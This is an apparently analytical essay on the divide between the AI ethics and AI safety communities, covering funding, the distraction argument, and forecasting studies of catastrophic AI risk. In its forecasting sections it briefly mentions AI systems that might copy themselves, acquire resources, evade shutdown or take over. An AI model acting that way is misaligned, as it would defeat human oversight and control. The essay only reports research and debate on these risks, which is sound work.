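Roytburg and Miller also say that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields. Their detailed results concern authors rather than papers, and show that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between the fields. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the field labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people through whom chains of any kind tend to pass. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent counted as mixed because their work contained keywords from both fields. A stray keyword was enough to count, but such a large share is still hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps.

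Separation does not explain the hostility either, since chemists rarely write papers with historians and neither group resents the other. The hostility needs another source, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention and funding.

### The distraction argument

The complaint about resources, usually called the distraction argument, became common in 2023. That summer, a *Nature* editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gebru made the argument then and again in 2026.

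The complaint that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms has a factual premise and a moral one. The factual premise is that the supply of attention, money and legislators' time is fixed, or nearly fixed, so whatever goes to catastrophic risk is lost to present harms. The moral premise is that the people AI is harming now have the first claim on that supply. The complaint fails if the factual premise is false, because present harms then lose nothing. If there is a loss but people harmed now don't have the first claim, the loss may be worth it, as when a hospital moves nurses from a routine ward to an emergency.

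The moral premise is easy to overlook because most people who make the argument also think the catastrophe is far-fetched. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for instance, told *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that focusing on it drew attention from more important things. For someone who believes this, the moral premise means only that real harms come before imaginary ones, which no safety researcher would deny. It becomes controversial when someone accepts that the danger is real and still wants present harms to come first.

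In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues make the most careful attempt to test the argument step by step. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) They divide the factual premise into four alleged effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, corporate control over public discussion of AI, and laws aimed at future systems. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

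Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives also dominated policy debates in tobacco and energy, though there they usually played risks down. Whatever the companies' motives, the researchers doubt that talking about catastrophe would be a good way to avoid regulation, since it is likely to alarm the public and bring on more rules.

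They also deny that attention is always zero-sum, but their evidence for this is weaker. They rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased, and that ethics organisations were still receiving grants. This rules out a collapse, but AI was constantly in the news that year, and interest in ethics might have grown faster if extinction had taken up fewer headlines. There is also some experimental evidence, though from a tiny study. Around the same time, a participant in a course on AI safety surveyed 82 people and found that those who had first answered questions about safety were no less concerned about bias afterwards.

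### Does one worry crowd out another?

Hoes and Gilardi later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people for three online studies between February and June 2024. All lived in the United States except half of the second study's 3,000 participants, who lived in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups.

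Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If the distraction argument holds for ordinary readers, headlines about extinction should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The effects were as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
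| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Only one of the six effects is negative, and it narrowly missed that threshold and did not reappear in the third study. The headlines did, however, make people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Throughout, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

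This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further and concluded that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

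Her caution is right, because people can rate one danger highly without rating another lower, but a foundation that spends more on one has less to spend on the others. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. They also measured the effect of five headlines on members of the public, whereas the people accused of being distracted are editors, donors and ministers, who have heard about AI and extinction for years.

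Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to produce lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want the public's help against catastrophic risk have a practical reason to talk about present harms. The two communities would also be less likely to compete for the public's attention than for a donor's.

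### Where the money goes

Public attention is also a poor guide to money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of how the field's research directions grew, found that funding and research almost never arrive together. Work on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. If attention and grants diverge this much within one field, survey experiments cannot settle whether one field is taking the other's funding.

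Funding for AI safety has grown sharply since 2023. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a dozen other funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice.

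Funding for the ethics community's concerns has also grown, from a much lower base. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to a joint initiative called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* names education and the arts as priorities alongside democracy, labour and security. The initiative's pooled fund made its first grants in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for Gebru's institute DAIR, the AI Now Institute and several others. Two months later Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, became public; at $160 million, it was 320 times as large as DAIR's.

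On any reasonable count, philanthropists who fund AI safety now spend far more than those who fund AI ethics, and the gap is widening. These figures do not give a reliable ratio between the two fields, because Humanity AI pays for things that no ethics researcher would consider part of their field, and its total leaves out university posts, government grants and much else.

The widening gap supports the distraction argument only if ethics researchers would otherwise have received the money that went to safety, and the evidence is mostly against this. The big donors to the two fields are different people with different histories. Moskovitz was paying for work on catastrophic risk long before the 2023 letters, and nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving would have spent that billion dollars on algorithmic fairness. It says it is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm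 animal welfare in 2026, so even within one foundation the total amount of giving has not been fixed.

The donors overlap a little. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together, and Packard is also a member of Humanity AI. This could be displacement, but the sum is less than 0.1% of Humanity AI's $500 million.

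Ethics researchers who have lost grants may also have lost them for reasons unrelated to concerns about extinction. In 2025, the Trump administration ended or froze more than 3,800 NIH and NSF grants with about $3 billion still unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. Most of the grants had nothing to do with AI, but Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reports that the cuts affected work on AI literacy and a project to help people deal with online harassment and misinformation.

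People are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for the best candidates, and says its own main constraint is staff time. A graduate student who could audit hiring software or study deceptive models will probably do only one, and studying deceptive models now pays well. Competition for researchers seems the most plausible form of the distraction argument in 2026, but it has the least evidence, since nobody appears to have tracked how many researchers move from one field to the other or why.

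### Laws and officials' time

Legislators' time is limited, and the evidence about how they divide it is mostly anecdotal. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that governments could attend to present harms while people were talking about extinction, but not what California's legislators would have done with the hours they spent on the bill that Newsom vetoed.

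Britain provides the clearest case of an official body dropping work on a present harm. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told a committee of the UK Parliament (2025) that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which others were dealing with. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

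An institute has one remit and one budget, so the attention and money available here were close to fixed, and bias lost out to national security and crime. Kyle's priorities included biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the last two already harm people. Blaming the change on talk of extinction would require evidence that ministers would have kept bias in the remit if the safety community had been quieter. The excuse that others were dealing with bias also needs checking, because people would offer it whether or not it was true.

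### If both communities expected it soon

Agreement about the risk would weaken the moral premise of the distraction argument but not its factual one. An ethics researcher who came to expect a catastrophe within ten years would have much less reason to object to money for preventing it. The factual premise is that money spent on alignment would otherwise have gone to work such as auditing police software. Whether that is true depends on how foundations, universities and ministries behave, which a forecast about AI would not settle.

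Agreement on short timelines might even make the competition worse. Coefficient Giving cites its shorter timelines as a reason for nearly tripling its spending on AI safety in a year. So far the ethics community has lost little funding as a result, because it was never likely to get that money. If the Ford and MacArthur foundations came to share those timelines, they might move some of their money to AI safety, and DAIR would then have better grounds for complaint.

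## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk tried to agree on it?

The convergence claim is about what would happen if both communities shared a forecast, so it matters whether people with very different forecasts can persuade each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

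Some readers thought this was a poor test. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and could not absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only one subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

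### Eight weeks of argument

The second attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what evidence would change their minds. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Most were recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for the study.

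The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group and had to summarise what that person believed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

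The participants were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
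| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups persuaded each other even less than this small movement suggests. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity would survive. Only one cited the kind of general consideration that the two groups were debating, namely how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

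People in this kind of exercise often fail to persuade their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such a collaboration said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said that nobody's had, and about 41 per cent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the stalemate. The simplest was that the participants had not understood each other. At the end of the project, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everybody and distrusted theory without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought alignment was technically difficult and that competition would make companies careless.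 They also credited them with an argument the concerned participants seldom made, that a terrible outcome calls for great caution even if it is unlikely. Misunderstanding therefore seems an unlikely cause, though people can summarise a view without seeing why anybody finds it convincing.

### How to score a crux

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things from AI over the next few years. If so, they might agree about what certain events would mean for the risk and disagree only about whether those events would happen. Participants and moderators thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, almost all of which will have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened.

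Those two numbers, together with a person's original forecast, fix a third. Suppose somebody puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent. They see a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring event, which would lower their forecast to 6.2 per cent. To be consistent, they must raise it to 29.7 per cent if the event doesn't happen, because the two possible forecasts have to average out at the present one:

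0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

A question's "value of information" is the amount by which a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the catastrophe. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero for somebody who is sure either way and highest at 50 per cent. For a probability *p* it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

With logarithms to base 10, a 25 per cent forecast has an entropy of 0.244. The expected entropy after the answer arrives is 0.20 × H(6.2%) + 0.80 × H(29.7%), or about 0.232. Asking the question is therefore expected to remove about 0.013, roughly 5 per cent of the original uncertainty, which was typical of the concerned participants' best questions. The median sceptic's best question was expected to remove nearly 10 per cent of their uncertainty, although sceptics had much less to remove.

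A question can score badly if the answer that would most change a forecast is very unlikely. The median sceptic said their forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they put the chance of this at about 0.25 per cent, so they expected the question to change their forecast very little.

The study also paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and scored how much closer each answer would bring the two. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with a pair from the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

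| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake saw a 15 per cent chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael 31.5 per cent. Combining these into a single probability of about 22 per cent, the study estimates that the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent. (The study scores disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A plain weighted average of the last two gaps gives about 21.7 points, which is much the same.)

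Resolving this crux would bring Yael and Blake closer together only if nothing alarming turned up and Yael became less worried. Bad news would move them further apart, because Yael would become much more frightened and Blake hardly at all.

Evidence might still settle the dispute despite these low scores. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 per cent can coherently see at most a 10 per cent chance that it will ever rise above 1 per cent, because their possible future forecasts must average 0.1 per cent. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out, if both sides expected a question to bring them together, they would already disagree less. Large changes of mind therefore have to come from events that people did not expect. The study also scored each question separately, so its results cannot show how several surprises together would affect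 the dispute.

The result is still a problem for the convergence claim, because the answers to many of the questions about what AI would be able to do would have made little difference to either group's forecast of catastrophe. The median participant on each side would not have changed their forecast if AI systems had published academic review articles and built several of the most popular phone apps by themselves, or if the American economy had grown faster. The median sceptic thought AI more likely to solve new mathematical problems by 2030 than the median concerned participant did (20 against 10 per cent), but neither would have changed their forecast much if it did.

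### Whose change of mind counts

For each group, the most informative question that could be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' median forecast would rise to 1 per cent if the typical superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more, and would otherwise fall to 0.02 per cent. The concerned participants' median forecast would fall to 6 per cent if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, and would otherwise rise to about 32 per cent.

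Of all the questions due to be answered by 2030, the one about whether alignment researchers would stay worried was expected to widen the gap between sceptics and concerned participants most, by about 10 per cent for a typical pair. The most likely outcome was that the researchers would stay worried, which would make the concerned participants more worried and leave the sceptics as they were. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question would not have changed their views at all. One said that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

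People may follow their peers out of conformity, or because several people whose judgement they trust have probably learned something if they all become alarmed. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reason is likelier, though they could not separate the two. Either way, this suggests that forecasts do not spread easily from one community to another. Since the two communities seldom work together, an ethics researcher may treat a survey showing that safety researchers have become more worried as evidence only of what safety researchers believe. A few respected colleagues at FAccT who changed their minds would probably have more effect.

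### The same machines, centuries apart

The groups also differed over the longer term, though less than their final forecasts of existential catastrophe suggest. Those forecasts differed by a factor of more than 150, but both groups thought it very likely that somebody would develop "powerful AI" by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 88 per cent. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields.

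A supporter of the convergence claim could reply that this was the wrong timeline. The study also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned participants' median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". So people can agree on when "human-level" AI will arrive and still disagree by four centuries on when it will displace humans in this way. The sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

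The gap also shrank when the study used a wider list of disasters that covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

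Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly. The last row shows the closest agreement in the study, and it is the main point of 80,000 Hours' newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). But nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and the participants themselves said such numbers should be treated with humility.

The first row seems more useful. The groups' forecasts for the wider list of outcomes before 2100 differed by a factor of about five, which is still large but far less than the gap on existential catastrophe. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned participants, 4 per cent against 2, to one outcome on the list, in which people misuse AI and human well-being falls sharply as a result. Ethics researchers worry a great deal about what powerful people will do with AI, so comparing the communities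 only on extinction may exaggerate how far apart their forecasts are.

Agreement about economic growth would not have settled the matter either, because participants disagreed about what growth would mean for the risk. The median concerned participant saw a 43 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic saw a 2 per cent chance. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others took it as a sign of how dangerous AI had become.

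### Slow worlds and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to vanish within a few decades. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

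They also disagreed about arguments with many steps. Several sceptics said that many things would all have to go wrong before humanity died out, while a concerned participant said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both arguments involve multiplying probabilities. If catastrophe needs five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, its probability is about 3 per cent. If survival needs five independent safeguards, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, its probability is about 33 per cent, so catastrophe is twice as likely as survival. The result depends on which outcome a person treats as needing explanation.

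How fast the world changes is a factual question, and how much to trust long arguments is a question of epistemic standards. Nothing in the results suggests that the sceptics cared any less about extinction. But the study collected probability estimates and hardly covered values, so it would probably have missed any moral difference.

### Does the number matter?

Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts alarming. One wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high". The median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave a 32 per cent chance.

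For this sceptic, the disagreement that had occupied 22 people for eight weeks made no practical difference. Similarly, Stevenson's union and company agree on the wage while still disputing the cost of living. Official bodies sometimes reason in the same way. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk management frameworks call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", a level that normally makes mitigation mandatory. Once a risk is above such a threshold, it matters much less whether it is 10 or 30 per cent.

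If many people think like this sceptic, the communities could agree on policy without agreeing on a forecast. It would also mean that their different forecasts do not explain the divide. But this was one person's remark, and the study did not measure what its participants would support. The remark is also ambiguous, since "the same response" could mean a ban on the largest models or a modest research budget.

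A bigger limitation of the collaboration as evidence about the divide is that its sceptics were mostly superforecasters, not AI ethics researchers. They were willing to estimate the probability of extinction, while some critics doubt that such estimates mean anything. The institute had chosen them partly for being collaborative and paid them by the hour, and nothing suggests that they shared the grievances of people who saw Google push out Gebru and Mitchell. If even they could not reach agreement, ethics researchers may find it harder still. But superforecasters have usually thought hard about their forecasts, and an ethics researcher who has never tried to make one might change their mind more.

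The study's participants also never reached the agreement that the convergence claim is about. The study shows how hard it is to get people to share a forecast, but not what they would do if they did.

### Larger groups

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looked at more people in less depth. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. The rest saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

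Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. Fifteen per cent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't know it.

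This explanation is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. And the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration remained sceptical even though they had spent a median of 80 hours studying the subject and could explain instrumental convergence well.

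Field also gave the experts a short reading, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. None clearly changed opinions. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, which was too few to detect anything but a large effect. The survey's response rate was about 10 per cent, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers.

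Of all the experts, 77 per cent wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of them must have held both views. Like the sceptic who thought 1 per cent was too high, they could doubt the strongest warnings and still want somebody to work on the problem.

Field's "tool" group is also a poor stand-in for the AI ethics community, because its members tended to want very capable AI sooner. One respondent came closer to that community's position, writing that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". A person with that view might accept a higher probability of catastrophe and still think safety researchers were focused on the wrong culprit.

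*Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has since set up. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so much of what looks like disagreement may be experts saying they are unsure.

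In May and June 2026 the panel came close to directly testing whether people's fear of AI depends on how soon they expect it to advance. Its members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years in two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

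| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is the best support for the convergence claim in any of these studies. When experts imagined faster progress, their median forecast for the century rose fivefold to 10 per cent, and nobody had to change their moral views. The effect may have limits, since that is still well below the 32 per cent that the median concerned participant gave an even worse event in 2023. The medians also do not show how much the experts still disagreed about the rapid scenario.

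The panel was also more worried about some of the ethics community's concerns if AI progress is rapid. In that case, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more authoritarian states cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. An ethics researcher who came to expect rapid progress could therefore conclude that work on surveillance had become more urgent and stay in the same job.

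None of these studies asked AI ethics researchers which laws and research they would support if the risk of catastrophe were 10 per cent. Asking them would test the convergence claim more directly than another attempt to agree on the probability, because people can say what they would do about a 10 per cent risk without believing the risk is that high.

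## Do the two communities accept the same things as evidence?

To say what they would do about a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, ethics researchers would have to reason as safety researchers do. They would have to accept that somebody can estimate such a probability and that the estimate is a sensible basis for a decision. Some critics of AI safety reject both assumptions.

The convergence claim is slanted in the same way. People who think any probability of catastrophe is guesswork have no estimate of their own to raise from 0.1 to 10 per cent, so they cannot reach agreement that way. They would first have to accept the safety community's methods, which would resolve a large part of the disagreement before anyone compared forecasts.

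### Forecasts and case files

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that these reinforce one another. In its example, a student who worries about AI joins a forum, decides there to work on AI risk, takes a job at an AI company and reads the forum's papers in the evenings. In the paper's view, this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, so outsiders have to understand the culture to evaluate the claims.

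That may be true, but a belief can spread through a close-knit group and still be correct. The ethics community also has its own conferences, funders and convictions, which Ahmed and colleagues leave for others to study. Some people who take the risk seriously make some of the same criticisms. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, calls the risk important but distrusts estimates such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070, partly because some arguments are more likely than others to be discovered and passed on. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

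Safety researchers rely heavily on subjective probabilities, which are numbers expressing a person's degree of belief. They also write scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research until machines far surpass people. They argue from mechanism, as in the case for instrumental convergence. They also test what models can do, which is the closest of these practices to ordinary laboratory science, but the results still need interpreting. METR (2025) found "significant disagreement" about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply, and surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they differed.

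Ethics researchers more often start from people who have already suffered harm. They document cases, audit products, collect testimony and study how institutions use AI. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) opens with Brian Russell, one of more than 20,000 people whom a Michigan algorithm falsely flagged for unemployment benefit fraud. Russell went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. The paper then sorts 283 AI failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause, using a database of over 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down after release or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

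From these cases Raji and colleagues conclude that much of the debate rests on a "functionality assumption", an unexamined belief that AI products work. They find it among ethics researchers too. For example, auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely check whether it can identify good workers. They also find it in the fear of losing control of AI, which they call "extremely premature". They reason that an AI system cannot be dangerously good at pursuing the wrong goal if the industry cannot get it to pursue any goal reliably.

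This was a fair criticism of benefit-fraud software, but it applies much less to the AI agents of 2026. The database also included only failures, so it cannot show how often AI systems fail, and old systems are a poor guide to new kinds. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trendline through the few deaths AI has caused would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe current technology and not the future systems that people fear.

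The two sets of methods mostly suit different questions. Case files can show who was hurt and why, which forecasts can't, but they can't document harms that haven't happened. People can also use both methods. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covers catastrophic risks and also reprints a table of functionality failures that matches the one by Raji and colleagues. The conflict over evidence becomes serious when a government has to choose between options and one of them is supported only by forecasts.

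### The case against probabilities of doom

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest objection to such forecasts in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no good reference class. The Industrial Revolution and the extinction of other animals reveal little about whether anybody can build a superintelligent machine or keep control of it.

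Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government, so estimates of AI risk rest on personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

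A forecaster might still ask to be trusted because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does too, except that it never goes below 1 per cent, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better on a standard scoring rule.

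That figure is so large partly because the forecasters face different events, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both forecast the same events, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. But no one makes that many either, so the objection still holds.

They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Some scoring rules infinitely penalize anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, but barely penalize exaggerating a tiny risk. A forecaster with only a vague range in mind therefore does best to report the upper end.

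They leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they find those reasons less persuasive and think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. They argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This is a political principle, and somebody could accept everything they say about reference classes and still reject it. One reader asked whether the same uncertainty applies to the essay's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast, and it has no better reference class.

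### Two surveys, two questions

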